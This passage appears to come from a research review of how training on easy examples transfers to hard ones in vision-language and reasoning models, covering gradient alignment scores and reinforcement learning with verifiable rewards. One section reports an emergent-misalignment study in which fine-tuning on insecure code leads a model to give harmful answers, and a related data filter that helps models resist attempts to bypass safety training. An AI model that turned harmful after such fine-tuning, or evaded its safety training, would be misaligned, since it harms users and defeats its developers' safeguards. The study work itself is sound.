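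Printed values in a chart are easy to put into words, but the height of a curve between two gridlines is not. Geometric figures are harder still when many lines meet, since a full description has to cover every intersection, angle and relative position. For some tasks, a description leaves out almost everything. A paragraph cannot describe photographs well enough for a reader to judge which of two looks more like a third, and when the task is to locate an object, the answer is a position in the picture. Endo and Yeung-Levy excluded locating objects from their two-model experiment because the task is purely perceptual.

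A caption written without the question may omit the detail needed to answer it. For example, a general caption of a street may mention the cars but omit the number plate that the question is about. Both the note-taker in *Downscaling Intelligence* and the observer in PRCO are therefore given the question before they write.

Models can even do worse with plain text than with images when the source is a document. Sun and colleagues tested five models on questions about scientific papers, after removing the questions that depend on tables and figures. All five did better with images of the pages than with the extracted text. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 77.3% with the images and 51.9% with the text. The researchers attribute the gap to the many such pages in the models' training data, though the layout may also help.

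Tu and colleagues give another reason not to replace images with captions during training: the image encoder learns nothing from text. Their model always answers from the image, but training penalises it when its predictions differ from those it would make from a good caption. It needs no captions after training. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points on maths benchmarks and 2.4 on general ones.

### Harder problems or only another format

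None of these seven studies trains a model on simple instances of a task and tests it on hard ones. Self-distillation and TIGER change the format and then test on the same benchmark or on others, without controlling difficulty. The work on captions, small models and geometry uses benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions. *Process then Retrieve* varies neither difficulty nor training.

*Seeing Isn't Enough* comes closest to testing the effect of difficulty. It compares how three larger models from 2026, without extra training, handle problems given as text and as images. With images, they lost an average of 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 points on GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. The loss in points was larger on the harder benchmark, but for Gemma 4 31B the relative increase in errors was smaller. Its error rate rose from 3.3% to 6.0% on MATH-500, an increase of about 80%, and from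 23.9% to 34.0% on GPQA, an increase of about 40%.

The results in *Reading, Not Thinking* suggest the opposite. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on school maths problems, which need several steps of arithmetic, and 9 on GPQA. With a prompt that did not ask for working, the loss was largest where the model most needed to write out its steps.

Problems with a known number of steps would make a direct test easy. Researchers could apply self-distillation or TIGER to short problems only, then measure the performance gap between text and images on long ones. If the model had merely failed to use its reasoning on images, the gap should stay small as problems get longer. If it misreads a small share of the items in an image, the gap should grow again with each added item.

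## Gradient alignment as a predictor of transfer

All of these comparisons come from testing models after training. Park and colleagues also examined training by measuring whether an update computed from simple images would lower the loss on hard ones. If that measurement could predict which training recipes will work, developers could drop bad ones early.

A gradient gives how steeply the loss rises as each weight in the model increases, and a training step moves the weights slightly against the gradient. When the gradients of two groups of examples point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on one group also lowers it on the other.

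### What one small step does

Let L_hard be the average loss on hard images, θ the model's weights and η the learning rate. The average gradients on simple and hard images are g_simple and g_hard, both computed from the solution tokens only. If the model takes a step on one example with gradient g, a first-order expansion gives the change in the hard loss:

$$L_{\text{hard}}(\theta-\eta g)-L_{\text{hard}}(\theta)=-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{hard}},g\rangle+O(\eta^2)$$

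The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. Averaging over simple examples turns the first term into −η⟨g_hard, g_simple⟩, and averaging over hard examples turns it into −η⟨g_hard, g_hard⟩. As η shrinks towards zero, the remaining terms vanish and the ratio of the two changes becomes the gradient alignment score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\langle g_{\text{simple}},g_{\text{hard}}\rangle}{\langle g_{\text{hard}},g_{\text{hard}}\rangle}$$

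This ratio is the reduction in loss on hard data from one gradient step on simple data, divided by the reduction from one step on hard data. It is a one-step counterpart of the supervision gap recovered, which uses accuracy instead of loss.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradients g_hard = (3, 4) and g_simple = (2, 1). Their inner product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and the inner product of g_hard with itself is 25, so the score is 10/25 = 0.4. At a learning rate of 0.01, a step on hard data lowers the hard loss by about 0.25, and a step on simple data lowers it by about 0.10.

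If g_simple were (2, −3) instead, the inner product would be −6 and the score −0.24. Each training step on simple data would raise the hard loss by about 0.06. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs a toy model in which this happens. The right answer is 0 for easy prompts and 1 for hard ones, but the model represents some easy and hard prompts almost identically. An update that makes 0 more likely on one of these easy prompts also makes it more likely on the similar hard prompt. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on some problems can lower a language model's probability of producing correct solutions to others.

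The first-order term predicts the change in loss well only if the slope of the loss changes little over the step. Park and colleagues state their theorem for a "Lipschitz" loss, which ordinarily means a limit on how steep the loss can be, but their proof needs a bound on the second derivative, which limits how fast the steepness changes. If M is that bound and ‖g‖ is the length of g, the remaining terms add up to at most Mη²‖g‖²/2. With M = 10 and g = (2, 1), this maximum is 0.0025 at a learning rate of 0.01, far less than the predicted fall of 0.10. At a learning rate of 0.4, the maximum and the predicted fall are both 4, so the remaining terms could cancel the fall completely.

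### Direction, length and the optimiser

The score depends on the length of g_simple as well as its direction. Doubling g_simple from (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles the score to 0.8, because the step is twice as long. Park and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity, which depends on direction alone:

$$\cos=\frac{\langle g_{\text{simple}},g_{\text{hard}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{simple}}\|\,\|g_{\text{hard}}\|}$$

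In the example, the cosine is 10/(√5 × 5), or about 0.89, both before and after the doubling. The gradients are nearly parallel, and the score was only 0.4 because g_simple is short.

Park and colleagues consider the cosine less faithful to training because it ignores how far the weights move. But the score can also mislead when a gradient is long. With g_simple = (6, 3), the score would be 1.2, but this would not mean that simple examples are better training data than hard ones, because a higher learning rate would lengthen the steps on hard data just as well.

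The score can also rise because the hard gradient has shrunk. Suppose g_hard falls to (0.3, 0.4) while g_simple stays at (2, 1). The score jumps from 0.4 to 4, but a step on simple data now lowers the hard loss by 0.01 instead of 0.10. High alignment therefore helps most when the gradients are large, which is usually early in training. For this reason, Park and colleagues plot the score against the average length of the gradients on simple images.

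That reasoning suits plain gradient descent better than Adam, the optimiser they used. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. With Park's settings, a step follows

$$h(g)=\frac{0.1\,g+0.9\,m}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2+0.999\,v}+10^{-8}}$$

instead of g. If all the gradients doubled in length and stayed that way, the top and bottom of the fraction would both double and the step would hardly change. The length of the hard gradient still affects how much the hard loss falls, but the length of the simple one matters much less than the score implies.

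Park and colleagues therefore computed a third measure, which replaces g with h(g) in both steps. Saving Adam's running averages would have taken 138 GB per checkpoint, so they estimated m and v from simple images at the current weights. Estimating m this way makes the measure less sensitive, because a step on a hard example is now nine tenths simple gradient. If the divisor is about the same for all examples, a score of s becomes s/(0.1 + 0.9s), so 0.4 becomes 0.87 and 0.8 becomes 0.98. A score of −0.24 becomes about +2, because the step on hard data then raises the hard loss, as the step on simple data does.

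To save space, Park and colleagues also compressed each gradient from 8 billion numbers, one per model weight, to 4,096. They used a random projection, which makes each new number a random weighted sum of the old ones and roughly preserves inner products. For two unrelated gradients, the typical error in the cosine is 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so compression could hide small differences between recipes but not create large ones.

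### An earlier link between gradients and difficulty

Researchers had already connected gradients with difficulty in image classifiers. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) argue that networks generalise when the gradients of different examples agree, a property they call coherence. In one of their illustrations, each of four training examples has one feature of its own, and all four share another. The average gradient is four times as large for the shared feature's weight as for each of the others, so the network mostly learns the shared feature and can then handle a new example that has it.

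One study called an image easy if a network reliably learned it early in training and hard if the network learned it late. Easy images had much more coherent gradients than hard ones. But when a network trained on a single image at a time, it fitted easy images no faster than hard ones. Difficulty in this sense depends on how much an image has in common with the rest of the training set.

Chatterjee and Zielinski tested transfer from hard images to easy ones. A network trained on hard images classified 17% of easy images correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on other easy images. Training on hard examples is therefore not always enough to perform well on easy ones. They did not test how well training on easy images transfers to hard ones.

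### Scores for the different recipes

Park and colleagues compared Image, Text+Image and Mix training on Consecutive Table Readout. Mix had the highest alignment scores while the gradients were large. Its loss on hard images fell sharply at the start and kept falling, consistent with its better accuracy on longer tables. Mix adds Image-via-Text examples to Text+Image, so learning to transcribe images seems to have made the ordinary image examples more useful for hard images.

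On Table Readout, Mix+ had higher scores than Mix throughout training, and Align-Mix+ had higher scores than Mix+ in the early steps, when its gradients were also larger. This order matches the recipes' accuracy on hard images. The results were similar with the cosine on Table Readout and with the Adam measure on both tasks.

### Reading the picture and solving the puzzle

To find out what the hard text examples contribute, Park and colleagues divided the loss on a hard image into two parts. When the model transcribes an image before solving it, the probability of the whole output splits as follows:

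$$-\log P(\text{text},\text{solution}\mid\text{image})=-\log P(\text{text}\mid\text{image})-\log P(\text{solution}\mid\text{image},\text{text})$$

The first term on the right is the conversion loss and the second is the solution loss. Park and colleagues average each over its own tokens and separately track a third loss for solving the image directly, without transcribing it.

On Table Readout, Mix reached the same conversion loss on hard images as Mix+, but a much higher solution loss. Simple examples were enough for the model to learn to transcribe hard tables about as well as it did under any of these recipes, but not to follow the longer paths, even when given a correct transcription.

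Another run started with Mix and switched to Mix+ partway through training. The conversion loss barely changed after the switch, but the solution loss and the direct loss both dropped almost to the level of a model trained on Mix+ from the start. The hard text can therefore be added after the model has learned to read the pictures.

Although the Align phase contains only simple examples, it gave the model a better start on both parts. By the end of training, Align-Mix+ had a lower solution loss than even Image-via-Text+, and its direct loss had also improved.

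The losses on Visual Analogy followed a similar pattern, but Mix+ itself often made transcription errors there. Matching its conversion loss shows that hard text adds little to transcription, but a model that does so can still transcribe poorly. Table Readout is an easy test of conversion because its hard tables are no larger than its simple ones. The solution loss also assumes a perfect transcription, so it leaves out any harm from the model's own copying errors.

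### How far these results support prediction

The scores agree with the outcomes, but Park and colleagues compared only three recipes on each task, and a measure unrelated to accuracy would rank three recipes correctly one time in six. They report no correlation between score and accuracy, and they took the scores from checkpoints of runs they had carried out anyway. They say the gradient results helped inspire the Align phase. The score was useful for that, but this doesn't show that it can predict how an untried recipe will do.

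The score also needs hard images with correct solutions, which a developer relying on simple-to-hard generalisation lacks. A small set may be enough to estimate the gradient, but a developer who has one can also use it to measure accuracy directly. The developer cares about accuracy, which a low average loss doesn't guarantee. On the table puzzles, a model that gets 34 of 35 numbers right has a low average loss but still fails the puzzle.

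The derivation is also limited to a single small step. A run on 120,000 examples takes about 940 steps, and both gradients change along the way. A recipe could start with poor alignment and improve, or start well and then overfit the simple examples.

A subtler problem is that g_simple includes only simple images that the model answers directly, which make up a sixth of the examples in Mix+. The score therefore ignores the rest of the training data, including the hard text, which may lower the loss on hard images by itself. To measure the effect of a Mix+ step, one would replace g_simple with the average gradient of the whole mixture. The published score shows only that simple images become more useful for hard ones in a model that is also learning from hard text.

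Grid Navigation would be an obvious test of the score, because the 7B Qwen model did much worse on it with the Align phase than without it. If the score predicts transfer well, it should show worse alignment there, but Park and colleagues measured gradients only on the two table tasks.

### Alignment measured before training

*OmniTaskonomy* (Ge, Qin et al., 2026) measured alignment before training and compared it with transfer across many more tasks. It tested whether learning to produce images helps a model answer questions about images, using BAGEL, a model that can do both. Each copy of BAGEL was trained on about 50,000 examples of one of 19 image-producing tasks, such as drawing a depth map or reassembling a shuffled picture, and then on 50,000 ordinary examples of questions and instructions about images. The transfer gain is the copy's accuracy minus that of a model trained only on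 the second stage, averaged over three runs.

Ge and colleagues measured alignment as the cosine between gradients on the image-producing task and gradients on the test questions, all computed on the original BAGEL. They included only 100,352 of the model's billions of weights, from the normalisation steps before attention, where earlier tests on two pairs of matched tasks had shown the strongest alignment.

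They analysed the seven visual abilities with more than 500 test questions. The table averages each one over all 19 image-producing tasks.

| Ability | Mean alignment | Mean gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.186 | +1.32 |
| Category recognition | 0.108 | +0.44 |
| Appearance | 0.019 | +0.01 |
| 2D spatial relations | −0.001 | −0.40 |
| Metric 3D relations | −0.005 | +1.75 |
| Depth | −0.038 | +0.07 |
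| Visual correspondence | −0.246 | −2.25 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.795, but with seven points its 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.97. The correlation also depends heavily on one row, visual correspondence (finding the same point in two images). Without that row, it drops to about 0.39, which is not distinguishable from zero with only six points. Metric 3D relations, which include judging whether one object is far from another, gained the most although their alignment was almost exactly zero.

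Across all 133 pairs of an image-producing task and an ability, the correlation between gradient alignment and gains was 0.529, so alignment accounts for about 28% of the variation in gains. These pairs are not independent, because each ability appears 19 times. Some of the correlation may reflect differences between abilities, such as counting being easier to improve than visual correspondence. The pooled correlation therefore does not show how well alignment predicts which of the 19 tasks a developer should train on to improve counting.

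*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows that a pooled correlation can be misleading. It studies function vectors rather than gradients. Function vectors are directions in a model's internal activations that make it perform a task. Across thousands of vector pairs, cosine similarity correlated only weakly with transfer, between −0.20 and 0.13. Once the researchers accounted for which task each pair came from, cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the remaining variation.

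Ge and colleagues also measured the loss itself on two matched tasks, in which the model gives the same answer either as a picture or as text. In the first task, the model reassembles a shuffled picture. Training on 30,000 examples with only picture answers reduced the loss on text answers from 0.43 to 0.28. In the second task, the model puts views at different zoom levels in order. Training on 30,000 examples reduced the loss on text answers from 0.29 to 0.22, but a separate run with 10,000 examples raised it to 0.32. Gradient alignment measured on the original model cannot capture a loss that rises after 10,000 examples but falls after 30,000.

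### Choosing training problems by alignment

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer gains anything by acting on the alignment score, which a correlation alone does not show. It used alignment to choose problems for reinforcement learning. In a typical round, the model attempts each of 5,120 candidate problems 16 times. The method then computes the cosine similarity between each problem's gradient and the average gradient on a small, trusted validation set, and trains the model on the best-aligned quarter of the problems. It repeats the selection every ten steps so that the scores stay current as the model changes.

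These gradients point towards higher reward rather than lower loss. Yang and colleagues prove that if every answer is scored as either right or wrong, the expected gradient for a problem points in the direction that most increases the chance of solving it. This avoids the mismatch between loss and accuracy in Park's score.

They compared the method with three others. The first chooses problems at random, and the second prefers problems the model solves about half the time. The third, LearnAlign, uses the similarity of gradients within the training set, without a validation set. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

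| Training data | GradAlign | LearnAlign | Half-solved | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, half with random rewards | 44.4 | 39.1 | 15.2 | 37.2 |
| Mixed problems, 12% from the target game | 34.0 | 28.2 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| Uncurated problems from the web | 47.1 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 |

Alignment was most useful when much of the training data was worthless or irrelevant. In the first row, the rewards for half of the problems were coin flips. These problems made up only 17.8% of the method's first selection. Preferring problems that the model solves half the time raised their share to 81.8%, because coin-flip rewards look the same as the rewards for such problems. In the second row, the target was Countdown, a number game, and 92.9% of the problems in the first selection were Countdown problems.

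On the web problems, where few examples are wrong, the gain over random choice was only about 2 points. Selection adds about 65% to the computation needed for training, and the comparisons use equal numbers of steps, so the random method used less computation. Yang and colleagues argue that more steps would not have helped it, because its accuracy on the maths tests fell after step 120.

Part of this study comes close to testing simple-to-hard transfer, because the validation problems came from the 2022 AMC, a US school maths competition, while the tests included the harder AIME. With half the rewards random, selecting training problems by gradient alignment gave an AIME score of 20.5%, compared with 15.8% for random selection. With the web problems, the score rose only from 17.2% to 18.3%, which could be chance. The candidate training problems also included hard ones, so the study shows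 that easier validation problems can help select training data for a harder test, but not that easy training data is enough.

In the study, training directly on the hard validation problems improved accuracy on those problems but not on the tests. Using them only to score other problems worked better, which weakens the objection that anyone who has hard examples should just train on them. Scoring also required very few validation problems, with accuracy on Countdown at 32.7% using 10 and 34.0% using 100.

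Yang and colleagues got better results with the cosine than with the inner product, while Park and colleagues preferred a score that keeps the gradient's length. This may be because Park's group averaged over many examples, while Yang's group scored each problem separately from a few attempts, which probably made the length of each gradient mostly noise.

Even the cosines were noisy. When Yang and colleagues scored the same problems twice with fresh attempts, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.30 with 32 attempts per problem and 0.79 with 512. Noisy scores can still improve a selection of more than a thousand problems, because many of the errors average out, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether any one problem is worth training on. Earlier work had linked hard problems that a model seems unable to learn to differences in gradient similarity, but *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*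 (2026) raises the related concern that the labels marking a problem as unlearnable may themselves be unreliable.

### A signal that appears only after fine-tuning

Gradient alignment measured on the original model can also miss a connection that later becomes strong. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) found this in a study of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The study took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and measured how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers from the fine-tuned model.

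The table shows how often a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Chance is 50%.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.1 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.2 | 60.4 |

Screening the data with the original Mistral model would have made the secure code look slightly more dangerous. After fine-tuning, Mistral's gradients separated the two kinds of code well. In Qwen, the signal was weak both before and after fine-tuning. It also depended on which model's harmful answers were used, since the fine-tuned Qwen model's figure fell to 24.7% with answers from Mistral.

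An untuned model's gradients did work for a broader task. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to score about 939,000 general fine-tuning examples and removed the 20% whose gradients aligned most with those of unsafe responses. Across three model families, models trained on the remaining examples resisted attempts to bypass their safety training better than models trained on the full set. The researchers suggest that the link between insecure code and unrelated harm is more indirect, and so depends more on the particular model and its state.

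Alignment may also have to develop during training for hard puzzles. On Table Readout, Park's main training phase began with better alignment when it followed the Align phase. A low alignment score on the starting model would therefore be a weak reason to give up on simple images, since a short first phase might raise it.

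## Reinforcement learning on easy problems

In supervised fine-tuning, a hard problem always produces a gradient because it comes with a solution for the model to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a correct answer itself before it can learn from one, so it may learn nothing from a problem that is too hard.

### When every attempt fails

Most of the work on this question uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group:

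$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores +2.65 and each failure scores −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the problem gives no learning signal.

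If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

The chance of at least one success is about 8% when p is 1%, and 94% when p is 30%. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success rises from 8% to 34%. The model then gets usable feedback on that problem more than four times as often, without being given a solution.

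Many problems in ordinary training sets give no signal at first. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on about 17,000 maths problems. It failed all 32 attempts on more than half of them.

Occasional success on a problem doesn't guarantee normal progress either. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes hard problems on which the model keeps earning some rewards during training, but its success rate doesn't rise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* found that the success rate on such problems does rise, but only about a third as fast as on other hard problems.

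### How easy problems can unlock harder ones

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer that must carry out a chain of steps. The model already knows how to do the individual steps and must learn to apply them in the right order, but it is rewarded only for a correct final result. They proved that the model can learn short chains this way, but that the initial gradient is exponentially small for chains beyond a critical length. Supervised fine-tuning can teach these longer chains because it gives feedback on every step.

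When the training set mixes short and long chains, the model learns the short ones first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. This creates a curriculum, an order of training from easy to hard, without anyone scheduling it. Progress is steady when the ratio between one chain length and the next is small, but with a large ratio the model can plateau for a long time before it suddenly improves.

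Experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths showed the same pattern. With a gradual range of lengths, the model progressed steadily from shorter to longer numbers. With only a few widely spaced lengths, it made no progress on the longer multiplications for long periods, and never improved on some of them.

The proof assumes that the model almost never reaches the right answer without correct reasoning. Multiple-choice questions and maths problems with short numerical answers don't meet this condition, because a model can sometimes guess the answer.

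### Transfer from easy to hard tasks

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in five environments where a model acts over several turns: shopping on a website, answering questions with a search engine, crafting items in a game, doing household tasks and moving through a grid world. They split the tasks in each environment into easy and hard according to how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on them before training, then used GRPO to train separate copies of the model on the easy tasks and the hard tasks.

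The table gives the 7B model's scores on hard test tasks. The last column is the supervision gap recovered, calculated from the other three.

| Environment | Before training | After easy tasks | After hard tasks | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA (search) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft (crafting) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
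| ALFWorld (household) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

For the 3B model, the corresponding figures run from 81% to 118%, and in two environments training on easy tasks improved hard-test scores more than training on hard tasks did. Most of these ratios are more reliable than those from Hase's question-answering experiments, because hard training raised scores by 13 to 85 points here and by only a few points there.

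Much of what the models learned was probably how to operate the environment. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model's average number of turns per task fell from 10.8 to 4.2. Easy tasks can teach valid commands and the response layout just as well as hard tasks can. The skill carried over less reliably to other environments. When the 7B model trained on BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

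The 7B model also had some success on the hard tasks before training, scoring between 10 and 48. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so even a failed attempt can produce a training signal. These results therefore provide little evidence about problems that a model never solves.

The experiments by Mordig and colleagues on generated word problems come closer to that case. One kind of problem requires the model to combine several quantities, and the training problems had 2 to 10 of them. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B solved 4% of problems with 10 quantities and none with 16 or more. After GRPO training on randomly ordered problems, it solved 94% of those with 10 and 53% of those with 16 or more. The second result is strong evidence for simple-to-hard generalisation, since no training problem had more than 10 quantities. The model could already solve 59% of problems with up to 6 quantities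 before training, so the easier problems provided a reward signal from the start.

#### Comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

Mordig and colleagues trained the same models on the same easy problems with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning led to better performance on harder instances. Supervised fine-tuning used complete written solutions, while reinforcement learning used only a check of the final answer and its format, so the advantage of reinforcement learning can't come from better labels.

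The difference in results between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning could partly come from GRPO using more computation. The paper matches the number of updates between different orderings of the problems, but it does not describe a matched computing budget for the two training methods. For each GRPO update, the model has to write out several full attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning uses an existing solution.

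### Whether the order of problems matters

If easy problems make hard ones reachable, training on the easy ones first should help. Xi and colleagues compared training on easy tasks first, hard tasks first, a random mixture, and each half alone. Training on easy tasks first gave a higher overall score than training on hard tasks first in 9 of the 10 combinations of model and environment, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. This is the cleanest comparison because the two orders use the same tasks.

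Easy-first training beat the random mixture in 7 of the 10 combinations but was the best of all five recipes in only 5. For the 7B model, training on hard tasks alone gave the highest overall score in two environments.

Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit from ordering training problems by difficulty. They compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, all with the same number of updates. On the problems with 16 or more quantities, the 1B Llama model scored 52% after easy-to-hard training and 53% after random training. On another kind of word problem, with up to 5 steps in training and 11 or more in testing, the scores were 28% after easy-to-hard training and 27% after random training, up from 3% before training. The models' answers were also nearly the same length whatever the order.

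According to the theory of implicit curricula, an explicit schedule adds little here because these training sets contained every difficulty level in a continuous range. A random mixture therefore already had the small gaps in difficulty that allow steady progress.

#### The cost of reaching a given depth

Ordering can still change how quickly a model learns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how many training steps a model needs to reach 90% accuracy on logic problems of a given depth. Each problem lists facts and rules, such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows from them. Depth is the number of levels in the proof. The number of training steps T followed a power law in the depth D:

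$$T=a\,D^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ depended on which logical operators the problems used. With only "if–then" rules, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed. When the rules also included "and", "not", "or" and "for all", γ was 2.60, so doubling the depth required about six times as much training.

Wang and colleagues compared three sets of training problems for one of the simpler logics, which has "if–then" and "and". The table also shows how much more training each set needs when the depth quadruples.

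| Training problems | Exponent γ | Cost of four times the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Depth increases gradually during training | 1.33 | 6 times |
| All depths up to the target, mixed | 1.70 | 11 times |
| Target depth only | 2.36 | 26 times |

Easy problems clearly made training more efficient here, and introducing them first made it more efficient still. A total absence of rewards cannot explain the poor result in the last row, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time and so gets at least one of eight guesses right in 90% of groups. But many of those rewards would be for lucky guesses and so would teach the model little about logic.

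This result is compatible with Mordig's. Wang and colleagues measured the training needed to reach a fixed accuracy, while Mordig and colleagues measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training. Two orderings can reach the same final accuracy even if one gets there sooner, and Mordig's group acknowledges that ordering might affect training speed more than final performance.

The curriculum eventually includes problems of the target depth, so it is not simple-to-hard generalisation in the strict sense. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave models problems deeper than any in their training set, using the richest logic. Training on deeper problems let the models solve deeper problems at test time, but accuracy approached chance at around three times the training depth.

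Some easy problems can also be less useful for training than others. Training on the richest logic raised a 4B Qwen model's average score on eight maths, science and general reasoning benchmarks from 49.4% to 60.1%, while scores from training on the two simplest logics levelled off at around 52%. Richer logic also gave larger gains at comparable proof depths, so short proofs with varied rules may be better practice than problems with only one kind of rule.

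### When easy problems crowd out hard ones

Adding easy problems to the training set can make it harder for a model to learn problems that it almost never solves. Qu and colleagues collected 256 maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They trained the model on these problems alone or mixed with easier ones that it solved about 30% of the time. They also tested adding hints to the hard problems as a remedy.

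The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The first two columns are for the hard training problems, with one or 16 attempts allowed per problem. The last two are for problems from AIME and HMMT, two US school maths competitions, with one attempt allowed per problem.

| Training problems | Hard set, 1 attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
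| Hard only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard with hints + 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Without hints, adding 1,000 easy problems to the training set cut the single-attempt score on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning tends to keep improving where it already earns rewards instead of finding rewards elsewhere. Once the model starts to solve the easy problems, they dominate the updates.

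Dilution may also play a part. When only a fifth of the problems are hard, the model makes fewer attempts at them in the same number of steps. But dilution alone should only slow progress, and the share of hard problems solved levelled off when training included easy problems, whereas it kept rising without them. In another experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly delayed learning of the hard one, while a closely related one interfered less.

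Scores on the AIME and HMMT competitions, however, were higher when training included easy problems, probably because many competition problems are closer in difficulty to the easy set. Training on easy problems can therefore improve performance on fairly hard tests while holding back progress on the hardest problems.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) reports a similar pattern. Training on mixed difficulties mostly improved performance on easier problems, with only marginal gains on harder ones. Hard problems extended the model's abilities the most, but prolonged training on them could make it forget how to solve easy ones.

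#### Starting from part of a solution

The hints in Qu's method come from human-written solutions. For each hard problem, the method finds the shortest opening section of the solution that lets the model finish the problem correctly at least once. The model then trains on the problem both with and without this opening. It never trains to reproduce the opening, only to continue from it.

With the hints, 1,000 easy problems lowered the single-attempt score on the hard set only from 15.5% to 14.0%. The test gives no hints, so the model must have carried over what it learned from problems with hints. Qu and colleagues think this happens because the model often goes back over the steps in the hint as it reasons, and so also learns to continue from points it could reach by itself. When they told it not to repeat or refer to those steps, it did better on problems with hints and worse on those without.

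Supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions left the model at 2.0% on the hard set and lowered its AIME score from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu's method therefore makes better use of solutions to hard problems, but it still needs them, so it can't help where nobody knows how to solve the problems.

### What easy, medium and hard problems reinforce

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training problems by how often the original model solved them in eight attempts. Hard problems were those it failed every time, which indicates a low success rate but not necessarily zero. The study used two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

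Training on medium problems gave the largest gains on maths benchmarks. Easy problems gave smaller but stable gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set, which also included the hard ones.

To see why hard problems were unreliable, the researchers trained models on one problem at a time. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems improved it too, but many lowered it sharply. One harmful geometry problem required several steps with parallel lines and a labelled angle. The model wrote only the answer, 40, and received the full reward because it was correct. GRPO gives a rare success like this a large positive score, so it can strongly reinforce a lucky guess.

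In these one-problem runs, the model solved none of the hard test problems, whatever the difficulty of the training problem. Training on an easy or medium problem therefore helped only with other easy and medium problems.

#### Changes inside the model

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that respond to words typical of reasoning and tracked how those features changed during training.

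Training on easy problems mainly strengthened features linked to direct calculation and concise answers, and the models' responses became shorter. Medium problems strengthened features linked to checking a proof and drawing a conclusion. Thirty-five reasoning-related features emerged only with hard problems, compared with 5 that emerged only with easy problems and 4 only with medium ones. But hard problems also often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened superficial ones, such as those linked to the letters that label points in a geometry diagram.

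This fits the test results, but the method identifies features by the words they respond to, so a feature that responds to "therefore" may track a style of writing more than the quality of the reasoning. Using the features during training provides somewhat better evidence. When the researchers used them to adjust the size of updates and to rank attempts that had all received the same reward, the average benchmark score was 38.4, compared with 36.7 for ordinary training on all the problems.

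#### Making hard problems easier

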